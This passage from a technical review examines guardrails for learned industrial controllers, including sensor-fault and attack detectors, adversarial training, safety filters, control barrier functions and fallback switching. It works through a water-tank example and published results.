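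With three gauges, a guardrail can send the controller the middle reading. If two gauges read 2.50 m and 2.51 m, the middle reading stays within that range, however wrong the third gauge is. With only two sensors, a guardrail can detect a disagreement but not which sensor is wrong, as with the two thermometers that drifted apart in the cooling trials. Luo and colleagues add that even well-calibrated thermometers may differ slightly because they sit at different points, so any such comparison needs a tolerance.

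Voting also relies on sensors failing independently. If the same deposit builds up on two of the tank's three gauges, their wrong readings outvote the correct one.

### Comparing the level with the flows

Suppose the tank is on target when its gauge starts to read low, with the error growing by 0.005 m a minute. The reading never changes by more than 0.005 m in a minute, so it passes the rate check, which allows 0.02 m. The policy adds liquid to correct the low reading. After about 110 minutes the true level reaches its 3.0 m limit, while the gauge shows 2.45 m.

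A balance check can catch this because the flows determine how much the level should change. Each minute, it subtracts the change in the reading from the change that the flows imply:

$$r_t = \frac{u_{t-1}-0.2}{2} - (y_t - y_{t-1})$$

A single gap of 0.005 m could easily be noise, so the check subtracts a small allowance from each gap and accumulates the rest:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + r_t - 0.002)$$

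It raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds 0.05. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Random errors mostly cancel and the sum keeps returning to zero, but the drifting gauge adds 0.003 every minute. Ignoring noise, the alarm comes after 17 minutes, when the gauge is 0.085 m too low and the true level is only about 4 cm above target. The same check would catch the earlier stuck gauge, with the level rising by 1 cm a minute, after seven minutes instead of the hour it took to reach the limit. (A second sum with the sign reversed covers gauges that read too high.)

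Because of the allowance, a gauge that drifts by 0.002 m a minute never sets off the alarm, yet it takes the tank to its high limit in about four hours and 20 minutes. A smaller allowance would help only if the flow meters were accurate enough, since an inflow meter that reads 2% high already produces a false gap of 0.002 m a minute. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) gives a method for tuning such a detector to a chosen false-alarm rate, and also analyses attacks that stay just below the threshold. In the tank, an attacker who knew the settings could hide an error of $0.05 + 0.002t$ metres after $t$ minutes, or 17 cm after an hour.

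The check also measures only changes in the readings, so it cannot detect a gauge that has read 0.3 m too low since it was installed. Detecting this error requires a second gauge or a manual measurement.

If the guardrail responds to the alarm by holding the latest reading, the policy continues to act on a value that is 8.5 cm too low, and the tank still reaches its limit in just under two hours. A better estimate starts from a reading taken before the sum began to rise and adds the net flow since then. With a flow meter that is 2% wrong, this estimate could be off by 12 cm after an hour, so it gives staff time to act but cannot replace the gauge for long. For equipment that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) proposes estimating the sensor's error and compensating for it, so that the true current,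 not the false reading, settles at the setpoint.

However, the gauge may not be the faulty part. If a pipe leaks, the level reading is right and the assumed outflow is wrong. The balance check raises an alarm in this case too, but an estimate based on the old outflow would give the policy a level that doesn't reflect the leak. A second level gauge would distinguish the two cases.

### Learned detectors and the training range

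Many processes have no balance as simple as the tank's. For the air in a room, Xu and colleagues write the heat balance as

$$mC_p\frac{dT}{dt} = \dot m C_p\,(T^{sa}-T) + \dot q$$

Here $T$ is the room temperature, $m$ the thermal mass of the air and $C_p$ its specific heat. Air enters at temperature $T^{sa}$ and flow rate $\dot m$. The last term, $\dot q$, is the heat from everything else, including people, sunshine and the walls. Buildings rarely have sensors that measure it directly.

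A learned detector infers such relationships from records of normal operation. One common type is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. Because it is trained only on normal data, it should reconstruct unusual readings badly, and a large reconstruction error triggers the alarm.

A training-range test asks how far the current readings $x$ lie from the training data. A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance, here in squared form:

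$$z = (x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

The vector $\mu$ holds the average readings, and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the readings vary together. Suppose two flows normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, $z$ is about 4. If one is two above and the other two below, $z$ is 80, although each flow is within its usual range.

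Other tests also use the controller's actions. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) trains a network on the transitions that normally follow each state and action. In the tank, a rapid fall in level is unusual at an inflow of 0.2 cubic metres a minute, even though that inflow and a level of 2.6 m are both ordinary.

An alarm from a learned detector can mean either that a reading is false or that the process has changed. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) separates shifts in what a system observes from shifts in how its environment behaves. Replacing a false reading with a normal-looking value helps the policy, but if the reading is true, the replacement hides an emergency. When the cause is unclear, a warning or a handover is safer, and the developers of the ENEOS and Preferred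 Networks controller specified a warning.

Learned detectors also depend on their "normal" records being free of anomalies. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that earlier studies showed good results on clean data but did not compare many types of detector on data contaminated in the same way. This gap matters in buildings, where faults are common.

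### How quickly detectors notice a fault

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on an RL controller for the Lunar Lander game. Runs lasted up to 500 steps, with a fault introduced at step 166. For each case, the table gives results for the detector that best separated faulty from normal moments. The score is the chance that the detector rates a faulty moment as more unusual than a normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The delay is the average time to an alarm, counting runs without an alarm as 334 steps. The last column shows how many normal moments would trigger an alarm if the threshold were set to catch 95% of faulty ones.

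| Fault | Score | Delay (steps) | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Readings that drop to zero | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0% |
| Stuck actuator | 0.919 | 45 | 51% |
| Gradual change in the craft's response | 0.869 | 326 | 49% |
| Delayed readings | 0.697 | 323 | 85% |

Sudden sensor faults were easy to detect. For gradual changes and delays, which are common in plants, detectors usually either missed the fault until the end of the run or raised very many false alarms. A detector based on rolling statistics of recent readings detected the gradual change after 81 steps, but it was worse at separating faulty from normal moments.

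The cumulative sum did no better than guessing on average, although it works well in the tank. This is probably because it was adding up a general measure of unusualness, which can rise and fall for harmless reasons. In the tank it adds up a gap, and the flows determine what that gap should be when the gauge is right. *Time Constant* (2024) applied a cumulative sum to the time that pumps and valves in a real water treatment test plant took to produce their expected effect. In live attacks on the plant, this generally detected more than an alarm triggered when an operation took too long.

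Mittag and colleagues also found that one detector scored 0.90 mostly because its ratings rose towards the end of every flight, faulty or not. When they compared faulty and normal flights at the same step, the score fell to 0.54. Anyone testing a detector on a batch reactor should make the same comparison, because a batch's readings normally change from start to finish.

More complicated detectors have not clearly outperformed simple ones. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) used only the average of the readings and their similarity to the training data. Their detector matched or beat more elaborate ones with about 600 times less computation. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that comparing the likelihood of a transition forwards and in reverse did not improve detection over the forward prediction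 alone.

### Replacing faulty temperatures in a building

Xu and colleagues tested a complete chain from faulty sensor to controller in a detailed building simulation. A neural network predicts the current room temperature from the last 20 sets of readings and airflow settings. A second network, the selector, compares this prediction and the current sensor reading with the recent history, and chooses the one it estimates is closer to the true temperature. An ordinary RL controller then uses the chosen temperature to set the airflow.

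The injected faults were random temperatures between 10°C and 40°C. They affected single readings in some tests and lasted up to five minutes in others. The table shows how often temperatures in a four-zone building left the comfort range of 19–24°C, averaged over the zones. It also gives the energy cost on a scale where 100 is the cost of the unprotected controller when there are no faults.

| | No faults | 40% of readings, isolated faults | 80% of readings, isolated faults | Five-minute faults |
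|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, controller alone | 0.7% | 22% | 48% | 29% |
| Violations, with substitution | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 8.8% |
| Cost, controller alone | 100 | 85 | 73 | 82 |
| Cost, with substitution | 100 | 117 | 124 | 101 |

Replacing suspect sensor readings prevented nearly all the comfort violations caused by isolated faults, though energy costs rose by up to 24%. The unprotected controller's lower costs are not an advantage, because it failed to keep the rooms comfortable.

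The five-minute faults corrupted roughly 40% of readings, about the same share as in the second column, but caused ten times as many violations with substitution in place. This is probably because the prediction relies on recent readings, and a longer fault corrupts more of them. Faults in real buildings can last for days. Xu and colleagues did not test slow drift, which could shift both the reading and the prediction until neither was accurate enough for the selector to use. They also used random faults, so the results provide little evidence of how the selector would handle an attacker who knows how it works.

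### Adversarial training for detectors

Small changes calculated from a detector's gradients can make an attack look normal, just as similar changes can mislead a policy. Several groups have therefore applied adversarial training to detectors.

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, used records from a water treatment test plant in Singapore with 51 sensors and actuators. They made adversarial examples by altering the most influential values in records of 36 attacks, then trained three classifiers on these examples and on normal records. The best classifier reached 95% accuracy on the original attack records, which they had not used directly in training.

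That figure makes the classifiers look better than they were, because about 88% of the test records were normal. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 88%, and one of the three classifiers never raised one. The best classifier identified 34,060 of 53,900 attack records, or 63%, with no false alarms. The classifiers had also trained on altered versions of the test attacks, so the results are weak evidence about entirely new attacks. The attacks were recordings from 2015, so the attacker could not adapt to the classifiers.

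Pozdnyakov and colleagues compared defences for neural networks that diagnose faults in the Tennessee Eastman process. The table shows how often one of their three networks made correct diagnoses when the attacker could change each reading by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The repeated gradient attack uses the network's own gradients, while the copied-model attack uses gradients from an imitation of the network. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small change that causes an error.

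| Defence | No attack | Repeated gradient | Copied model | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial training at many strengths | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Autoencoder that cleans the readings | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Rounding the readings | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Distillation | not reported | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Adversarial training and rounding | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

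Adversarial training gave the most consistent protection, but it reduced accuracy without an attack from 0.90 to 0.77. Training at a single attack strength avoided this loss but did not protect against weaker or stronger attacks. Distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's outputs, makes gradients less useful to an attacker. It performed very well against the repeated gradient attack but failed against the attack that took its gradients from a copied model, so testing only the first attack would have overstated its protection. The comparison used the same six attacks against every defence, and an attack designed for a particular defence might be more effective.

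*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Anomaly Detection-Based IDS in OT Environments*, by Flatscher, Stojanović and Özdenizci, tested the strongest attacker, using a simulated water distribution network. The attacker had full knowledge of each trained autoencoder and calculated new attacks against it. When the attacker could change all 51 inputs, adversarial training raised the average change needed to hide an attack by about 75%. But the share of attack records that the attacker could not hide fell from 22.7% to 18.3%. That share also fell in three of the four settings where the attacker could change fewer inputs.

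Even an attacker limited to changing one input could get 39% of attack records past the original detector. The average change required was almost zero, which suggests that the detector would have missed most of those records without any change.

None of these three studies connected its detector to a controller, so their results don't show that a controller would withstand the same attacks. If the tank's balance check raises its alarm after 17 minutes and hands over to a PID loop that uses the same gauge, the tank will still overflow even though the detector worked. A detector can also miss a 2 cm error that does no harm. To show that the whole system is robust, a test has to run the detector, its response and the controller together, and measure whether the true level stays within its limits. Xu and colleagues did this for room temperatures, and they note that much of the earlier work on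 building sensors covered only detection and diagnosis.

### How many alarms are false

A detector that is wrong only 0.1% of the time still gives about 43 false alarms in a 30-day month if it runs once a minute, because it runs 43,200 times. If there is one real fault in that month and the detector catches it, only one alarm in 44 is genuine. Running a separate check on each of the 41 Tennessee Eastman measurements would give nearly 1,800 false alarms a month, or about 59 a day.

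*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* warns that false alarms can cause needless shutdowns or teach operators to ignore alerts. Automatic handover avoids the second problem, but changing controllers disturbs the plant. Luo and colleagues allowed two hours for the effects of each change to fade. If 43 false alarms a month each disturbed a plant for two hours, it would be disturbed for 12% of its operating time.

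Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones. Doubling the tank's threshold to 0.10 would delay the drift alarm from 17 minutes to 34, by which time the gauge would read 17 cm too low. Requiring two failed checks in a row before raising an alarm would cut 43 false alarms a month to about one every two years if errors were independent, but a disturbance that makes one check fail often lasts long enough to make the next one fail too.

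Short tests cannot show that the false-alarm rate is low enough either. The best classifier that Mustafa and colleagues trained produced no false alarms in 396,019 normal records, but at one record a second, those records cover only four and a half days. By the same calculation as for the Yokkaichi column, this result rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 20 false alarms a month.

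## Limiting and replacing unsafe control actions

A policy can choose a bad action even when every reading is correct, so its actions also need checks before they reach the equipment. The simplest output guardrail caps how far a valve can open. More elaborate guardrails calculate which actions are safe. They need a model of the process to do this, and they usually rely on the same sensors as the policy.

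### Fixed limits

A fixed limit keeps the action between $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$, and a rate limit keeps it within $\Delta$ of the previous action. Together they turn the policy's proposal $\pi(y_t)$ into

$$u_t=\min\big\{u_{\max},\;u_{t-1}+\Delta,\;\max\{u_{\min},\;u_{t-1}-\Delta,\;\pi(y_t)\}\big\}$$

Engineers used such limits long before learned controllers existed, and no single paper introduced them. The limits need neither a process model nor a sensor, so a false reading cannot disable them, but they only slow an accident down. If the example tank's inflow is capped at 0.3 cubic metres a minute, the level rises by at most 5 cm a minute and takes at least ten minutes to rise from its target to the 3.0 m limit. A cap of 0.2 cubic metres a minute would stop the rise, but the controller could then never refill the tank.

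A rate limit can even do harm. Suppose the inflow is 0.5 and may change by only 0.05 each minute. Reducing it to 0.2 takes six minutes, during which the level rises another 37.5 cm. The tank's rate limit should therefore apply only when the valve is opening.

Limits can also change with conditions. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026) describes a filter for buildings that have agreed to change their energy use for a few hours. The filter divides the remaining energy budget by the remaining time, so 30 kWh left for three hours gives an average of 10 kW. It then keeps heating power within a tolerance of that average. The tolerance widens when extra flexibility is useful.

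Another option is to limit what the policy controls. Brandner and Lucia compared their recipe-tuning policies with policies that controlled the simulated polymerisation reactor directly. They trained 288 direct policies, of which only 58 finished all 50 test batches, and the best of those broke a limit in 1.54% of the states it passed through. The three recipe policies broke no limits, and their batches finished on average more than an hour sooner than those of a manually tuned recipe. Training and testing used the same simulator, so the result is little guide to how either kind of policy would perform with an inaccurate model.

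### Removing actions that would break a limit

A guardrail with a process model can check each candidate action before the controller chooses one. If $\hat g$ is the predicted violation, the permitted set is

$$\mathcal U_{\text{safe}}(x_t)=\{u\in\mathcal U:\hat g(x_t,u)\le 0\}$$

When actions come from a list, the unsafe ones can be removed. With the tank at 2.9 m, an inflow of 0.4 would bring the next level to exactly the 3.0 m limit, so 0.5 and 0.6 are removed from a list that runs from 0 to 0.6 in steps of 0.1. The cooling trials used this method on up to 100,000 candidates at a time. For actions that come from a list, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, suggest training a classifier on past data to recognise those that lead to violations.

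Such checks can be very fast if the model is simple. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) applies two of them to every action in a simulated power grid with 48 generators. The first uses fixed factors to estimate the flow on each line and takes less than 2 milliseconds. The second predicts the grid's response by modeling the 48 generators as a single equivalent machine. The policy and both checks together take about 10 milliseconds on average, well within the 4-second limit. However, a one-machine model cannot represent generators in different regions swinging against each other, so the second check could approve an action that causes such swings. The system has also not been tested with delayed measurements.

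### The nearest safe action

A valve position can take any value in a range, so there is no list to shorten. A safety filter instead solves for the permitted action closest to the proposal:

$$u^*=\arg\min_u \tfrac12\|u-\pi(y_t)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(x_t,u)\le 0$$

Dalal and colleagues introduced a version that needs only a few lines of arithmetic. They assume that over one step the limited quantity changes in proportion to the action. If its present value is $c$, its limit is $C$, the proposed action is $a$, and $k$ is the change in the quantity per unit of action, the nearest safe action is

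$$a^*=a-\lambda k,\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\;\frac{c+k^{\mathsf T}a-C}{k^{\mathsf T}k}\right)$$

For the tank, let $a$ be the inflow minus the outflow, so that $k=0.5$. At a level of 2.9 m, the policy outputs an inflow of 0.5, which makes $a=0.3$. Then $\lambda=(2.9+0.15-3.0)/0.25=0.2$ and $a^*=0.2$, so the filter reduces the inflow to 0.4.

The formula is exact for this approximation only if at most one limit matters at a time. That assumption may be reasonable for a robot near a wall, but a cooling plant with 24 limits on its readings could easily approach several at once. The filter would then need a general optimisation routine.

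The filter also has to learn $k$ from data. Dalal and colleagues used 1,000 simulated episodes of random actions for each task, which plant managers would not allow on real equipment. The actions in ordinary operating records may vary too little for the records to replace these episodes, as in the cooling trials. In the simulated tasks, where an object had to stay away from boundaries, the filter prevented every violation during training and made learning faster. Dalal and colleagues had data-centre cooling in mind, but did not include it in these experiments.

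### Limiting the approach to a boundary

The filters above permit any speed as long as the next step stays within the limit. A control barrier function also restricts how quickly the process may approach it. Wieland and Allgöwer introduced the idea in 2007. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, give the modern definition. The designer chooses a function $b(x)$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. It is a control barrier function if, at every safe state, some available action satisfies

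$$\dot b(x,u) > -\alpha(b(x))$$

where $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases with $b$. The closer the process is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. A safety filter then looks for the nearest action that meets the condition (with $\ge$ in place of $>$). If the process starts in the safe region and every action meets the condition, it stays there.

For the tank, the natural choice is the gap to the limit, $b=3.0-h$. Suppose the gap may shrink by at most 20% a minute:

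$$3.0-h_{t+1}\;\ge\;0.8\,(3.0-h_t)$$

Substituting the tank equation gives the largest permitted inflow:

$$u_t\;\le\;0.2+0.4\,(3.0-h_t)$$

At a level of 2.8 m, the largest permitted inflow is 0.28 cubic metres a minute, so the filter cuts a proposed inflow of 0.5 to 0.28. A one-step check would have allowed up to 0.6. The same formula also brings the level back after a disturbance. At 3.1 m, the largest permitted inflow is 0.16, and the level falls by at least 2 cm in the next minute.

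The 20% figure is a tuning choice. A smaller percentage makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently, while 100% turns it back into a one-step check. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) adds a similar setting to a type of industrial filter that typically intervenes only at the boundary. The filter solves one small optimisation problem per step. If disturbances stay within a stated bound, it guarantees that the limits hold and that the process gradually recovers if it has left the safe region. A learned approximation can speed up the calculation, but the guarantee applies only to the exact version.

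### The margin for sensor error

The tank's filter does not have the true level $h_t$, only the reading $y_t$. If the gauge reads 0.3 m low, then $y_t=h_t-0.3$, and the filter's rule becomes

$$u_t\;\le\;0.2+0.4\,(3.0-y_t)\;=\;0.2+0.4\,(3.3-h_t)$$

This is the correct rule for a tank with a limit of 3.3 m, so the true level can approach 3.3 m while the filter works as designed.

The remedy is a margin. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error that could go undetected, so that the true level is at most $y_t+\varepsilon$. The filter has to be safe for that level too, and since a higher level always permits less inflow, it is enough to use the highest one:

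$$u_t\;\le\;0.2+0.4\,(3.0-\varepsilon-y_t)$$

With $\varepsilon=0.3$, the filter treats 2.7 m as the limit, so the true level cannot exceed 3.0 m even if the gauge reads 0.3 m low. When the gauge is accurate, the top 0.3 m of the tank goes unused.

For more complicated processes, Dean and colleagues derive a margin equal to $\varepsilon$ multiplied by the fastest rate at which the terms of the barrier condition can change with the state. In the tank only one term changes, and their formula gives the same result as above. Where the effect of an action depends on the state, the margin also grows with the size of the action, because a sensor error then makes the effects of larger actions harder to predict. They tested the method on a simulated Segway.

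The value of $\varepsilon$ depends on the checks described in the previous section. The tank's balance check can miss an error of $0.05+0.002t$ metres, where $t$ is the number of minutes since someone last verified the reading, so the margin has to grow with time. After 225 minutes it reaches 50 cm, and the filter's limit has dropped to the 2.5 m target. To keep operating normally, the plant needs either an independent level measurement more often than every 225 minutes or better evidence about how fast its gauges can drift.

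A fixed margin can be too small or too large. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) reports that one common method uses settings that do not adapt to the size of the error, so violations remain possible. A variant adjusts the settings, but past a certain error it guarantees safety only for an enlarged version of the safe region, much as the tank's limit moved from 3.0 to 3.3 m. According to *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), settings that are far too large make the control action fluctuate drastically in response to tiny changes in the state. In a plant, these fluctuations would wear out valves.

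### Looking several steps ahead

Suppose the tank's inlet valve can change the inflow by at most 0.1 cubic metres a minute each minute. The level is 2.8 m, the last inflow was 0.4, and the policy proposes 0.5. A one-step check approves this action because the next level would be 2.95 m. But the valve can then reduce the inflow only to 0.4 over the next minute, so once the action is taken, the level will inevitably reach 3.05 m.

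A predictive safety filter avoids this by planning the recovery before it approves the action. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, introduced a general version for nonlinear processes. At each step it solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\|\pi(y_t)-u_0\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\;\; x_i\in\mathcal X,\;\; u_i\in\mathcal U,\;\; x_N\in\mathcal S$$

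The plan starts from the present state, $x_0=x_t$. The sets $\mathcal X$ and $\mathcal U$ contain the allowed states and actions. The set $\mathcal S$ contains states from which a simple, already proven controller can keep the process safe indefinitely. The problem resembles the one in MPC, but the objective is to stay close to the policy's proposal rather than to run the process well. The filter works as follows:

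1. It searches for an $N$-step plan that begins as close as possible to the proposal, respects every limit and ends in $\mathcal S$.
2. If it finds one, it applies the first action. The rest of the plan shows that a safe way out exists.
3. If it finds none, it searches for a shorter plan that reaches $\mathcal S$ by the time the last successful plan would have done.
4. If that time has passed, the process is already in $\mathcal S$, and the simple controller takes over.

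For the slow valve, the filter cuts the proposed inflow from 0.5 to about 0.43. The inflow can then fall to 0.33, 0.23 and 0.20, and the level stops just below 3.0 m.

This basic version assumes a perfect model within a known region and keeps the process inside that region. A second version allows for uncertainty by tightening the limits for later steps, where predictions are less accurate, and keeps the process safe for the whole run with a chosen probability. Wabersich and Zeilinger demonstrated it on a simulated pendulum.

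A filter that looks ahead can also be less restrictive, because it does not have to assume a worst-case future. In a temperature-control example from *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025), a filter that looked 40 steps ahead kept two temperatures closer to their 20°C target than a standard barrier filter did.

### Shields from formal rules

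Some safety requirements are rules about sequences of events, such as "once the valve has opened, it must stay open for three minutes". Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced a way to enforce such rules on a learned policy in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Their shield is a program that software constructs from the rules and a simplified model, before the policy runs. The construction starts with $W_0$, the set of all states that break no rule, and repeatedly removes states from which the controller could be forced out:

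$$W_{k+1}=\{x\in W_k:\text{some } u \text{ gives } f(x,u,w)\in W_k \text{ for every possible disturbance } w\}$$

When the set stops shrinking, the controller can stay safe forever if it starts in any of the remaining states. The shield blocks any action that might leave this set.

Suppose the tank has an on-off valve that must stay open for at least three minutes once opened, and the level rises by 10 cm a minute while it is open. Opening the valve adds at least 30 cm, so the shield blocks the command to open it when the level is above 2.7 m. If the outflow could drop to 0.1 cubic metres a minute, the level might rise by 15 cm a minute, and the shield would block the command above 2.55 m.

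Calculating exactly which states are safe becomes impractical when there are many variables. If each of the 41 Tennessee Eastman measurements had only ten possible values, there would be $10^{41}$ combinations. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) puts the practical limit for a similar calculation at six continuous variables. For a simulated car with more than 40 observations, the researchers used two substitutes. A neural network that estimated whether each state was safe reduced violations considerably but gave no guarantee. Simulating each proposed action, followed by braking, prevented every violation. This worked because a stationary car is safe, but an unstable reactor has no equally simple way to stop.

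### Switching to a fallback controller

A guardrail can also stop correcting individual actions and hand over control completely. Lui Sha described the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A simple, well-tested controller stands by while a more capable but less trusted one runs the process. In its basic form, the switch is

$$u_t=\begin{cases}\pi(y_t)&\text{if } m(y_t,\pi(y_t))>m_{\min}\\ \pi_{\text{fallback}}(y_t)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

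where $m$ estimates the remaining safety margin. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that researchers have paid much less attention to the switching rule than to the other parts. In a plant the rule matters because each change of controller disturbs the process. With a single threshold, control could pass back and forth every few minutes. Two thresholds help: the tank might hand over at 2.85 m and return control only below 2.6 m. A PID fallback should also start from the valve's current position, because otherwise the error it has accumulated while idle could make the valve jump.

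A good fallback can be inefficient. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (2017) points out that data-centre operators can generally set the fans and water flow very high, which is expensive but keeps the air cool enough. Some processes have no such setting. For example, closing the tank's inlet prevents an overflow, but the tank then empties in 25 minutes from its target level.

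In an early experiment combining an attack detector with a switch, *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020), Xiong, Zhu and colleagues searched for small changes of state that would make a trained policy fail later. They trained a classifier to recognise the resulting dangerous states and a second policy whose only aim was to return to safety. The second policy took over whenever the classifier raised an alarm. They tested 20 policies for simulated robots, vehicles, a pendulum, a helicopter and an F-16 fighter jet. The defence succeeded in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the policy. The search was also a much better test than random changes. For the F-16, it caused failures in 2.6% of attempts, compared with 0.01% for random changes.

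These attacks moved the aircraft or robot itself, as a gust or a bump might, and the classifier received the machine's true state. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about false readings, which could mislead the classifier and the policy at the same time. The classifier and the second policy were both learned, so the defence also lacks the simple, trusted fallback that gives Simplex much of its appeal.

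### On average or at every step

All these guardrails try to enforce a limit at every step. Much of constrained RL, as mentioned earlier, limits violations only on average. The condition applies to the expected total, where $c_t$ is the violation at step $t$ and $\kappa$ is the allowance:

$$J_c(\pi)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le\kappa$$

A tank that spends one minute in every hundred at 3.5 m exceeds its limit by half a centimetre on average, and could satisfy such a rule. Per-step probabilities can be similarly misleading. If a controller acts once a minute and has a 99% chance of staying within its limit at each step, it will break the limit about 14 times a day. This is why Wabersich and Zeilinger's probability applies to the whole run.

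The common training method subtracts $\lambda$ times the violation from the reward and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as training proceeds:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_c-\kappa)\big)$$

The weight rises at a rate set by $\eta$ while the estimated violation $\hat J_c$ is above the allowance, and falls when the violation is below it. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues list this Lagrangian method as one remedy for ordinary RL's lack of guarantees. Su and colleagues classify it as a method that can encourage compliance but not guarantee it, and recent measurements support that classification.

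*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) compares strict and lenient treatment of temperature limits in a detailed simulation of a house with a heat pump. The table gives averages over three 14-day tests. One degree-hour of violation means one degree outside the comfort range for one hour.

| Controller | Treatment of the limits | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (degree-hours) | Computing time per step |
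|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Setpoint just above the lower limit | 2.50 | 59.1 | not reported |
| MPC | Moderate penalty | 2.16 | 6.5 | 4.0 s |
| RL | Moderate penalty | 2.11 | 13.1 | 0.00002 s |
| MPC | Strict | 2.30 | 4.3 | 4.3 s |
| RL | Strict, with adjustable weight | 2.81 | 7.5 | 0.00002 s |
| RL | Fixed penalty, 50 times larger | 3.10 | 3.8 | not reported |

Strict treatment raised energy use by 7% with MPC and 33% with RL. No controller could eliminate violations, because the house sometimes started outside the comfort range and had no cooling. With the allowance set to zero, the weight $\lambda$ in the RL training could only rise. Because this limit was impossible to meet, $\lambda$ reached the researchers' chosen ceiling in all ten runs, which turned the method into an ordinary penalty with an arbitrary weight.

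Four seconds of computing is acceptable for a controller that acts every 15 minutes but far too slow for one that acts every second. A predictive filter solves a similar problem to MPC and can also be too slow, though the delay depends on the model and the length of the plan. MPC had an advantage in these tests because its forecasts of the weather and the heat from occupants were exact.

Mathematical certificates also need careful reading. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) reports a simulated controller that reduced comfort violations by 67% compared with rule-based control and then passed a formal safety check with a margin of 2°C. About a third of the rule-based controller's violations remained, so the check presumably allowed a wider temperature range than the comfort limits or relied on a simplified model. The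 study's 27.6% energy saving came from a policy other than the certified one.

### Protection during training and in use

That certificate came after training, so it could not protect a building in which the policy was still learning. Bloor and colleagues note that process plants typically need strict limits both during and after training. A penalty is a particularly poor protection during training because the policy has to break a limit often enough to learn from the penalty, as Dalal and colleagues explain, and such violations are harmless only in a simulator.

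If some training must happen on the plant, a filter can check every trial action from the start. The developer can also start with a policy that already behaves sensibly. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, Braniff and Tian (2025) set a neural network's initial weights so that it exactly reproduces an MPC controller for a linear approximation of the process. Training then adapts the network to the process's real, nonlinear behaviour. In a simulated chemical reactor, this method did much better than a standard RL algorithm, especially when safety limits applied. But the starting controller's guarantees hold only for the linear approximation, and further training can change the controller's behaviour.

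### When the process model is wrong

The tank's barrier filter assumes an outflow of 0.2 cubic metres a minute. If a partial blockage reduces it to 0.1, the filter permits too much inflow, and the level can approach 3.25 m even with a perfect gauge. In a more complex process, even a small modelling error may make a filter fail. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the model can have this effect on a predictive filter.

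The usual remedy is another margin, which process engineers call a backoff. Bloor and colleagues describe methods that adjust the backoff until the limits hold with a chosen probability. For the tank, the filter could use the lowest plausible outflow, 0.1, but it would then no longer let the level stay above 2.75 m in normal conditions.

Margins for different errors add up. If the tank's filter allows for both the reduced outflow and a gauge that reads 0.3 m low, the highest level it can maintain in normal operation is 2.45 m, which is below the target. A wider margin no longer helps at that point, so the plant has to measure the outflow, improve the gauge, lower the target, or rely on separate protection against the worst combination of errors.

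### When no action is permitted

When the level is 2.8 m and the last inflow was 0.4, the slow valve can reduce the inflow only to 0.3 in the next minute, but the barrier rule permits at most 0.28. The filter cannot choose an inflow that satisfies the rule, because its designer ignored the speed of the valve. The definition of a control barrier function requires that some available action always meets the condition, so $3.0-h$ does not qualify for the slow valve.

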